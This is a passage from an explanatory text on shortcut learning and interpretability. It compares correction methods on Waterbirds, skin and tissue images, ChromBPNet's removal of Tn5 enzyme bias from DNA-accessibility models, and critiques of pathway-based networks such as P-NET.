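Group-robust training did not work reliably with the usual training settings. Sagawa's team found that large networks could memorise every training image, including the exceptions. The loss was then close to zero in all groups, so the worst group no longer stood out. On a set of celebrity portraits, where the task was to recognise blond hair and gender was the shortcut, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with both group-robust and ordinary training. On Waterbirds, it was 76.9% with group-robust training and 60.0% with ordinary training.

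The remedy was a much stronger penalty on large weights, 10,000 times the usual one for Waterbirds, which prevented memorisation. Worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6% with group-robust training but fell to 21.3% with ordinary training. A network that can no longer fit every image has to make some errors, and under ordinary training those errors fall on the rare group.

Small groups still had a larger gap between training and test accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to the loss of a group with n images, where C is a constant they chose by testing several values. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 images and 0.03 for one of 3,500, so training puts more weight on the small group than it would based on loss alone. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 90.5%.

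The next table gives the results on Waterbirds after a wider search for good settings.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Sampling equally from each group | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group-robust | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Equal sampling is much simpler and achieves most of the improvement here. It did not help on a language task in which models decide whether two sentences contradict each other, and words such as "never" often accompany a contradiction. Equal sampling lowered worst-group accuracy on that task from 66.4% to 64.8%, while group-robust training raised it to 77.7%.

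Average accuracy fell in both cases. Part of the drop is unavoidable, because the background predicts the type of bird in these data, so a network that ignores it loses useful information.

*Tackling Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2023) lists Waterbirds results for a dozen earlier approaches, with worst-group accuracy between 53.0% and 90.6%. One of them, Just Train Twice, reached 86.7% without using group labels to train the final network. It first trains a weaker network, then gives extra weight to the images that network gets wrong, on the assumption that most of them are exceptions. The researchers' own approach uses regression to remove the influence of the background from the activations during training. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.4% and an average accuracy of 95.0%, and the researchers could no longer reliably read the background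 from the activations.

### Retraining the last layer

In deep feature reweighting, the researcher trains the network normally, then freezes everything except the last layer and retrains that layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group. The method assumes that the network has already learned the core feature, as some hidden units did in the XOR simulations, and merely gives the shortcut too much weight. According to Delzer and Bender, the method's inventors matched group-robust training using a balanced set a quarter of the size of the original training data.

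Le and his co-authors tried last-layer retraining on the skin photographs. They also measured how much of each unit's heat map fell on the patch, and found that some units responded mainly to it. In one version, they disabled the units with more than 70% of their heat map on the patch before retraining. The table shows the share of test images that each network classified correctly.

| Network | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Cancer, no patch | Cancer, inserted patch |
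|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92% | 99% | 57% | 37% |
| Last layer retrained | 81% | 99% | 75% | 51% |
| Patch units disabled, last layer retrained | 81% | 99% | 77% | 56% |

Retraining raised the worst-group accuracy from 37% to 51%, mostly because the network became more likely to diagnose cancer. Accuracy on cancers without a patch rose even more, from 57% to 75%, while accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell. Adding a patch now lowered the detection rate by 24 percentage points, compared with 20 before retraining. An improvement in the worst group is therefore not enough to show that a network relies less on the artefact.

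This may be because the training data contained no cancers with patches. Another obstacle was that many units responded to the patch in some photographs and to the lesion in others, so neither reweighting nor disabling a unit could separate the two. Units that responded only to the artefact were even harder to find in vision transformers.

### Eight exceptions

Waterbirds has more exceptions to its shortcut than many medical datasets, which may contain only a handful. In 2026, Delzer and Bender compared correction methods on data with so few exceptions. For most tasks they made two training sets of 800 images. In one, the shortcut agreed with the label in 98% of each class, leaving eight exceptions per class. In the other, one class had the same skew, with eight exceptions, and the other class was split evenly. The validation data used to choose settings contained only two examples of each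 type of exception.

They included two newer methods. One, RR-ClArC, adapts the gradient penalty to a network's activations. It compares images of the same class with and without the artefact to find the direction in which the artefact shifts the activations, then penalises the network if its output changes when the activations move along that direction. It can therefore handle artefacts without a fixed location, such as a colour cast.

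Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses an image generator to edit each picture until the network's prediction changes. A teacher then judges whether the true class has also changed. If it hasn't, the network must have responded to something irrelevant, and CFKD adds the edited picture to the training data with its original label. Like the edited X-rays described earlier, these pictures supply exceptions that the collected data lack.

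The table gives accuracy averaged over the four groups, so rare groups count as much as common ones. Every correction except CFKD used true group labels.

| Task and shortcut | Uncorrected | Last layer retrained | Group-robust | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, boldness of a watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair, gender | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
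| Cancer in tissue, hospital's colour cast | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| The same, with healthy tissue split evenly between hospitals | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Growth stage of ovarian follicles, size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

RR-ClArC raised accuracy on test images where the watermark no longer predicted smiling, so its penalty changed more than the model's explanations. But it didn't help on one version of the tissue data, and small changes in its settings could produce very different results.

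CFKD performed best on six of the nine datasets in the study. However, Bender is one of its inventors, and the comparison gave it an advantage. The teacher would normally be a human expert, but the experiments used a network trained on data without the shortcut, so CFKD had information about the right rule that the other methods lacked.

Last-layer retraining had the opposite problem, in that it barely changed the weights. Its inventors recommend retraining on images that the network hasn't seen, but so few were available that Delzer and Bender reused training images, usually 32 of them. The network had already memorised nearly all of these, so the loss was tiny. The method did much better on the follicles, where there were 93 images per group. Group-robust training also started from a network that had already learned the shortcut, instead of guiding training from the beginning. These results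 show more about how the methods work with very few exceptions than about what either can achieve with plenty.

Having few exceptions also makes it hard to choose settings. If a group has two validation images, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a search through many settings will find some that get both images right by luck. On the follicle images, where even the rarest group had more than two validation images, the chosen version of another method scored 76.6% on the test data. A version that differed only in how it estimated the artefact's direction would have scored 81.1%.

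### Modelling the artefact separately

Grouping works only if some examples are free of the artefact or contradict it. When the measuring instrument affects every data point, no such examples exist. Studies of DNA accessibility have this problem. Cells keep much of their DNA tightly packed, and the transcription factors that regulate genes mostly bind where it is open. In ATAC-seq, a common method, the enzyme Tn5 cuts DNA wherever it can reach, and biologists count the cuts at each position. But Tn5 also cuts some short sequences more readily than others, so the counts depend on both the cell and the enzyme.

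A network trained to predict where the enzyme Tn5 cuts DNA from the sequence learns the influence of both the enzyme and the cell. Biologists examine such networks to discover motifs, the short sequence patterns that transcription factors recognise. But when a network is trained on the raw counts, many of the strongest patterns it uses to predict the exact positions of the cuts are Tn5's own preferences. Even with a faithful explanation of that network, a biologist could mistake a property of the enzyme for a property of the cell.

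ChromBPNet, which Anusri Pampari, Anshul Kundaje and colleagues developed, separates the two influences in stages:

1. A small network learns to predict the cuts in regions outside the accessible ones. Few transcription factors should be bound there, so the pattern of cuts depends mostly on the enzyme.
2. The researchers freeze this network.
3. They train a second, larger network on accessible regions. Its output and the frozen network's output together have to predict the observed cuts, so the second network needs to learn only what the first leaves unexplained.
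4. They remove the first network and examine the second.

ChromBPNet predicts where the cuts fall within a region by adding the two networks' scores for each position and then turning the sums into probabilities, which has the effect of multiplying the two networks' preferences. Suppose Tn5 on its own would cut position A three times as often as position B, and an experiment records 60 cuts at A and 40 at B. Dividing the observed ratio of 1.5 by the enzyme's ratio of 3 gives 0.5, so without the enzyme's preference, B would get twice as many cuts as A.

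Tn5's preferred sequences largely disappear from the second network's explanations, and the motifs of known transcription factors, such as CTCF, stand out. DNase-seq, an older method, provides a useful check because it uses a different enzyme, DNase I, which has its own sequence preferences. A motif that appears with both enzymes is unlikely to be an artefact of either.

The second network alone predicts the recorded cuts less well than the two networks together, because the enzyme's preference affects the measurements. As with Waterbirds, the model that scores lower on data like the training data is more useful to a scientist.

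The method fails if the first network learns too much or too little. If the supposedly inactive regions contain binding sites, the frozen first network may learn a real motif. Learning it again would then do little to improve the second network's predictions, so the motif disappears from the findings along with the artefact. If the first network is too simple to capture all of Tn5's preferences, the second network learns the rest. Researchers can look for both errors by examining the motifs in each network, but they need to know which patterns are due to Tn5. Where a transcription factor's motif resembles a sequence that Tn5 prefers, data from one enzyme may not be enough to tell them apart.

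### When another shortcut takes over

All these corrections depend on somebody having identified the artefact. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain the group labels automatically with SpRAy, which clusters heat maps. It grouped the portraits by background colour instead of gender. In one version of the tissue data, it picked out images with a black bar across them, which in that sample happened to occur only with healthy tissue. The researchers had not planned for either cue, and both might have been further shortcuts that correcting for gender or hospital would not have removed.

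Chen and her co-authors use a procedure that doesn't require naming an artefact. It finds the regions of a picture whose removal pushes the network towards a wrong class, fills them in, and trains the network on the altered picture with its original label. This encourages the network to use several cues instead of one. In one experiment, the procedure improved accuracy on two collections of drawings and other unusual renderings by 9.5% and 11.3%. But it treats core features and shortcuts alike. If it hides a bird's beak, the network may learn more about the wings or about the lake behind the bird.

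A network trained to ignore a known shortcut may learn another one instead. Ross and his co-authors trained a network on tiny images that either of two rules could classify perfectly. In one class, the four corner pixels had the same colour and three pixels at the top all had different colours, while in the other class neither was true. With ordinary training, the network always learned the corner rule. When the researchers penalised it for using the corners, it switched to the top pixels. If the top pixels had also been an artefact, the network would have passed a test with altered corners while still relying on an artefact.

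Replacing one shortcut with another can even make a network more fragile. Suppose a hospital's X-rays have both a distinctive marker and a distinctive contrast, which always occur together and agree with the diagnosis in 95% of cases. If we ignore the core feature, a linear model with the logistic loss does best when the two weights add up to log(0.95/0.05), about 2.94. Training from zero splits this evenly, 1.47 each. If a penalty forces the marker's weight to zero, the weight on contrast doubles to 2.94, and the predictions on familiar data stay the same.

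At a new hospital, the marker might still match the correct diagnosis while the contrast suggests the opposite one. The original model's two contributions would cancel, so it would favour neither diagnosis. The corrected model would give the wrong diagnosis with 95% confidence. In Hill's work with the knee X-rays, a network prevented from learning one cue learned another, which suggests that such replacements also happen with real images. Worst-group accuracy would not reveal the replacement in this example if the researchers had defined the groups by the marker alone.

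Ross and his co-authors also used this effect to produce a set of networks that rely on different inputs. They trained a first network without marking any inputs to ignore, forbade the inputs with the largest gradients, trained a second network, and repeated the process. On the tiny images, the second network found the other rule and the third did no better than guessing, which suggests that the data contained only two usable rules. On the digits with grey squares, the second network recovered normal accuracy although nobody had pointed out the squares, but some later networks began to use the squares again. A person who knows the subject still has to decide which network uses the right inputs.

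## When built-in knowledge produces the finding

Many biologists copy a database of genes and pathways into a network's architecture, so that every hidden unit has a biological name. They then treat the most important units as findings about a disease. Because of this wiring, the network may rank some genes highly whatever the patients' data contain, just as Lemos's model of the solar system had to produce equal and opposite forces however the planets moved.

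### P-NET

A pathway is a group of molecules that work together on a task in the cell, such as repairing DNA. Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, built a network called P-NET from Reactome, a curated database of pathways. The network had to distinguish primary prostate cancers from advanced ones, which had spread and resisted treatment. They trained and tested it on the tumours of 1,013 patients, 333 of whom had advanced cancer.

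P-NET has units for 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways (the original paper counts 3,007). Each gene's unit receives three inputs, which record whether the gene is mutated, has extra copies or has lost copies. The gene's unit connects only to pathways that contain the gene, and small pathways connect only to the larger ones they belong to. Each of these layers computes

y = tanh((M ∗ W)ᵀx + b)

where x is the layer's input, W its weights and b a list of constants. M is a mask with a 1 wherever Reactome records a connection and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying M and W entry by entry removes all the other connections, which leaves about 71,000 weights. A fully connected network with the same units would have more than 270 million.

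After training, the researchers score each unit's importance in three steps:

1. For each test patient, a method called DeepLIFT compares the network's output with its output for a baseline input. It divides the difference among the units of a layer, much as Integrated Gradients divides it among the inputs.
2. They add up each unit's scores over all the patients and ignore the sign of the total.
3. If a unit has exceptionally many connections (more than five standard deviations above the average), they divide its score by that number.

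They then interpret a pathway's high score as evidence that the pathway may contribute to advanced disease. P-NET had an AUC of 0.93, and its top genes included *AR*, *PTEN*, *RB1* and *TP53*, all known to drive prostate cancer. It also ranked *MDM4* highly, which was less expected.

### Retraining the same network

Any such ranking depends partly on chance. Suppose two units, A and B, receive the same signal s, and the output has to equal s. The network can use only A, only B or half of each, and its predictions will be identical. This redundancy is common in cells, where one protein often influences another by several routes.

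In *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*, Fortelny and Bock (2020) used small simulated networks to demonstrate the problem. When they repeatedly retrained a network with two redundant units, one unit's importance tended to fall as the other's rose (a correlation of −0.79). Dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training, largely solved this. The network could no longer rely on just one of the two units, so both received similar importance every time.

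In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) retrained P-NET with 50 new random seeds. The new networks predicted about as well as the original. Many units kept similar scores, but a considerable number did not. In each of the two highest pathway layers, the original network's top unit ranked second in the new networks.

DTox, a network that predicts whether chemicals are toxic, was much less stable. Correlations between the importance scores of retrained copies ranged from 0.98 to −0.98, so two researchers using different copies could have reported nearly opposite findings. This is another case of the problem of many equally accurate models, although here every copy has the same named units.

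### Scores from data with nothing to discover

Averaging over many seeds removes this variation but not any error that all the copies share. For example, suppose one pathway contains two genes and another contains 20. Every gene's input is 1 in advanced cancers and 0 in primary ones, so all genes are equally informative. If each gene adds 0.1 to its pathway's unit, and the output sums the two units, the small pathway contributes 0.2 and the large one 2.0. The large pathway appears ten times as important only because it has more genes.

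Esser-Skala and Fortelny ran this test on P-NET. They altered the data so that every gene was mutated and had extra copies in all the advanced cancers, and was normal in all the primary ones. In another experiment, they kept the real genetic data but assigned the labels at random. They trained 51 networks on each version.

| Training data | AUC | What can make one unit score higher than another |
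|---|---|---|
| Real data, new seeds | About the same as the original | The disease, the network's wiring and random starting weights |
| Every gene equally informative | Close to 1 | The wiring and random starting weights |
| Shuffled labels | Close to 0.5 | The wiring, starting weights, how often each gene is altered, and chance patterns |

With equally informative genes, some units consistently scored much higher than others. The scores from shuffled labels were also reproducible, and they were about as large as the scores from the real labels. The two sets had a correlation of 0.48, even though the shuffled networks had learned nothing that held for new patients. (The published methods do not say whether each network received a fresh shuffle. If all of them shared one, chance patterns in it would account for some of the reproducibility.)

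A unit's importance was closely related to its position in the network. Importance correlated strongly with the number of other units that can send the unit information, directly or indirectly, and with the number of shortest paths that run through it. It correlated less with the number of direct connections, which is the only thing P-NET's built-in correction accounts for.

A unit's position also depends on what biologists have chosen to study. *Critical assessment in the age of AI* (Schwartz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of nearly 600,000 publications on about 20,000 human genes. A handful of genes had thousands of publications each, while hundreds had none. Well-studied genes are likely to have more recorded connections, so a network built from those records may give them high scores and appear to confirm that they deserved the attention.

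### Subtracting the background

Esser-Skala and Fortelny corrected the scores by averaging them over the retrained networks, putting the real and shuffled scores on the same scale, and subtracting the shuffled score from the real one. A positive result means a unit matters more with the real labels than with random ones. *AR*, the gene for the male hormone receptor, had a highly positive result, and *MDM4* also stayed positive. The result for *TP53* was negative, so its high original score was not evidence of a link to advanced disease.

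The researchers attribute *TP53*'s original score to its position in the network, but how often the gene is mutated in tumours may also matter. *TP53* is among the most frequently mutated genes in cancer, and Miller, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*, found that when there was nothing to learn, P-NET ranked a gene higher the more often it was altered. A negative result doesn't mean that *TP53* is irrelevant, since other research links it to advanced prostate cancer. If a gene is well connected, often mutated and important, subtraction may remove a true finding.

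Esser-Skala and Fortelny also trained P-NET separately on lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancers, again to predict whether the cancer had spread. The importance scores for any two of these cancers had a correlation between 0.55 and 0.83 before correction, and between −0.02 and 0.47 after it. Much of what looked like a finding about one cancer would therefore have appeared for another too.

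These figures are better evidence against the raw scores than for the corrected ones. Replacing every score with a random number would also lower the correlations to about zero, and some agreement between cancers is probably real because they share driver genes. The results for *AR* and *MDM4* are more encouraging because other evidence supports both.

### Random pathways

Developers of these networks often argue that building in real biology improves predictions. Elmarakeby and colleagues compared P-NET with a fully connected network that had the same number of weights, and P-NET did significantly better when both were trained on up to 500 patients. But P-NET also had sparser connections, which can reduce overfitting whether or not the connections are biologically correct. A fairer comparison would use an equally sparse network with randomised connections.

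In *Sparsity is All You Need*, Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) replaced the connections in 15 published models with random ones, keeping the number of connections per unit the same. They trained the original and randomized versions on 20 random splits of each dataset. The table shows some of the average results.

| Model and task | Measure | Real pathways | Random pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
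| P-NET, advanced prostate cancer | AUC | 0.899 | 0.887 to 0.896 |
| PINNet, Alzheimer's disease | AUC | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| PathGNN, long-term survival | AUC | 0.693 | 0.687 |
| DeepKEGG, return of cancer | AUC | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| PathDNN, response to drugs | R² | 0.801 | 0.806 |

(P-NET has a range because the researchers randomised the links between genes and pathways, the links among pathways, or both.) None of the 15 models did significantly better with real pathways. Three, including DeepKEGG and PathDNN, did significantly better with random ones, though the differences were very small. Where the original developers had published settings, Caranzano and colleagues used them for both the real and random versions, which if anything favoured the real pathways.

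Pedersen, Tesileanu and colleagues (2023) had reached the opposite conclusion about P-NET in *Reusability report*. They trained 30 networks with Reactome's connections and 30 with random ones, and the networks with random connections had a significantly lower area under the precision–recall curve. This measure is related to the AUC but puts more emphasis on how many of the cancers flagged as advanced really are advanced.

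Pedersen and colleagues changed the random seed but always tested on the same 102 patients, whereas Caranzano's experiment changed the patients each time. P-NET's score varied by only about 0.01 between seeds in the first study, and its AUC varied by about 0.02 in the second. If the random networks' scores varied as little between seeds as P-NET's, even a drop of 0.01 would be statistically significant, but it might disappear with another 102 patients. Pedersen and colleagues also kept only the total number of connections the same, so their random networks may have lost the arrangement in which some units have many connections and others few. That arrangement could help prediction even with the wrong genes attached.

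Caranzano's result is therefore the better guide to whether P-NET's accuracy depends on correct biology, but it may not apply to other models. *Graph Structured Neural Networks for Perturbation Biology* (2024) reports that a network built on real molecular interactions performed 24% better on average than one with randomised interactions, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 40%. The network predicted how cells respond to interventions, which may depend more directly on which molecule acts on which. In *DeePathNet* (2024), real pathways helped the model identify subtypes of breast cancer but made little difference when it predicted drug responses or types of cancer.

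Caranzano and colleagues also compared explanations of models built with real pathways and with random ones. An independent database linked 21 of DeepKEGG's 100 most important inputs to tumours when the model used real pathways, and 20 when it used random ones. For two other models, PASNet and BINN, the input rankings correlated moderately between the two versions, at 0.40 and 0.56. A network can therefore find relevant genes without correct pathways, and a list of known cancer genes is not evidence that its pathway units are meaningful. However, the comparison covers only the inputs, which are the same genes in both versions, and doesn't test the ranking of the pathways themselves.

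### Concept leakage

Even a stable, corrected score for a pathway's unit may not be about that pathway. The mask determines which genes can feed into the unit, but the loss does not require the unit to measure what its label describes.

Suppose a unit labelled "DNA repair" receives inputs from 50 genes, and only one of them helps to predict advanced cancer. Training may raise that gene's weight and shrink the other 49 weights to nearly zero. A high score for "DNA repair" is then a score for that one gene. If the gene also belongs to a pathway labelled "cell death", the random seed may determine which of the two labels receives the high score.

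*Strategies to include prior knowledge in omics analysis with deep neural networks* (2025), a review of such models, describes a worse case, in which the mechanism that matters is missing from the database. Its genes usually also belong to other pathways, so their signal still reaches the output, but through units named after those other pathways. A researcher would then see a high score for one of them and no sign that the right pathway was missing. The review recommends treating these interpretations as suggestions.

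Concept leakage is the general name for this problem, in which a unit labelled with a human concept also carries other information. It can occur even when researchers train the units to match their labels. For example, a network might have to estimate whether an X-ray shows an enlarged heart before it makes a diagnosis. If it gives enlarged hearts a score of 0.9 at one hospital and 0.8 at another, a doctor would read both scores as "enlarged heart", but the later layers could use the difference to identify the hospital.

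P-NET is even less protected against leakage, because its training data contain no measurements of pathway activity for its pathway units to match. The gene units are safer, since each one receives information about only one gene. This may be why the most convincing findings from P-NET concern genes.

### Planted signals and false connections

Miller and colleagues, who include several of P-NET's developers, tested the network by planting a signal in real tumour data. They divided the patients into two groups at random, so that no real difference remained, and then altered one gene more often in one group. Whenever P-NET predicted the group better than chance, it ranked the altered gene first. This is good evidence that gene scores can be right when the signal is strong enough, but a single altered gene is easy to find, and the test did not cover pathways.

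In the same study, adding inherited variants to the tumour data moved *BRCA2* from 388th to 78th of 4,854 genes. Earlier research had linked inherited *BRCA2* mutations to the spread of prostate cancer, so the ranking improved even though the predictions did not. *BRCA2* ranked first when P-NET used inherited variants alone, but that result is weaker because the network predicted poorly from those data, and in the simulations, rankings meant little when a network's predictions were close to chance.

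Another defence is that training can correct a faulty database. Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues (2026), in *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning*, tested this on a network that models how signals travel inside cells. They added 100 random connections to each copy of the network and measured the size of these connections' weights after training, relative to the weights of the database's own connections. A ratio of 0 would mean that training had removed the false connections, and a ratio of 1 would mean that it had treated both kinds alike.

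The ratio was below 1 in seven of nine combinations of dataset and penalty on large weights. Both exceptions came from the larger of two immune-cell datasets, and one was the setting that predicted best on that dataset. A researcher who chose the most accurate network there would have kept the false connections at full strength. The method also cannot restore a connection that is missing from the database.

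### The laboratory tests of *MDM4*

The strongest argument for P-NET is that its developers took one of its less expected genes to the laboratory. *MDM4* produces a protein that restrains p53, the tumour-suppressing protein made by *TP53*. Elmarakeby and colleagues gathered three kinds of evidence:

- **An earlier screen.** For a study published before P-NET, Hwang and colleagues had introduced a pooled library of 17,255 genes into prostate cancer cells, so that different cells overproduced different gene products. Cells with too much *MDM4* tended to resist enzalutamide, a drug for advanced prostate cancer.
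- **Gene editing.** Disabling *MDM4* in four lines of prostate cancer cells reduced their viability by about 50% to 80% after 12 days, compared with cells that received a harmless control.
- **A drug.** Cells with a normal *TP53* gene were more sensitive to RO-5963, which blocks the *MDM4* protein, than cells with a mutated one. This fits the idea that blocking *MDM4* frees p53 to act, although the drug also blocks a related protein, *MDM2*.

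These results don't depend on the network's wiring, so the evidence for *MDM4* doesn't come only from the database. *AI-driven precision diagnosis and treatment of prostate cancer* (2026) still lists *MDM4* as a potential treatment target. But the experiments show only that it matters to the survival and drug resistance of cancer cells in a dish, not that it makes cancer spread in patients.

It is also unclear how much the network contributed. Extra copies of *MDM4* were far more common in the advanced cancers than in the primary ones, and a standard statistical test on the raw counts gave a p-value below 0.00001. A simple comparison of gene counts could have identified *MDM4* as a candidate. The developers did not disable any genes that P-NET had ranked low, so nobody knows whether its top genes would pass such experiments more often than others. The experiments also did not test any pathway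 unit.

### Controls for a claim about a pathway

Few developers have checked for these problems. Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed 25 models and found that developers had trained only one of them repeatedly, and had compared explanations with those from shuffled labels for only one, DTox. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 86 papers on such networks and found that only 22 compared a new model with another biologically informed one.

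Suppose a network gives a high score to a pathway, and a scientist wants to claim that the pathway contributes to advanced cancer. The following checks would each rule out a different mistake:

1. **Retrain with new seeds and new patients.** Changing only the seed, as Pedersen and colleagues did, cannot reveal a result that depends on which patients were in the test.
2. **Shuffle the labels many times.** The pathway's real score should exceed nearly all of its shuffled scores. With 3,073 pathways, about 31 would exceed 99% of their shuffled scores by chance, so the threshold has to be stricter than that.
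3. **Give the unit random genes.** If random sets of the same size, with as many links to the rest of the network, score as highly as the real set, the pathway's name adds nothing.
4. **Plant a signal in a known pathway.** The right unit should get the credit. Deleting that pathway from the network and retraining then shows which other units would receive it wrongly.
5. **Test the claim without the network.** An experiment should include genes or pathways with low scores, so that success can count in favour of the ranking.

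Agreement with published biology is a poor substitute for the last check. *A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer* (Wysocka, Wysocki and colleagues, 2023) describes using existing knowledge to validate a model's results and to reject or flag those that don't match. This can catch obvious errors. But if the same knowledge determined the model's connections, some agreement is guaranteed, and the filter may remove the only new results.
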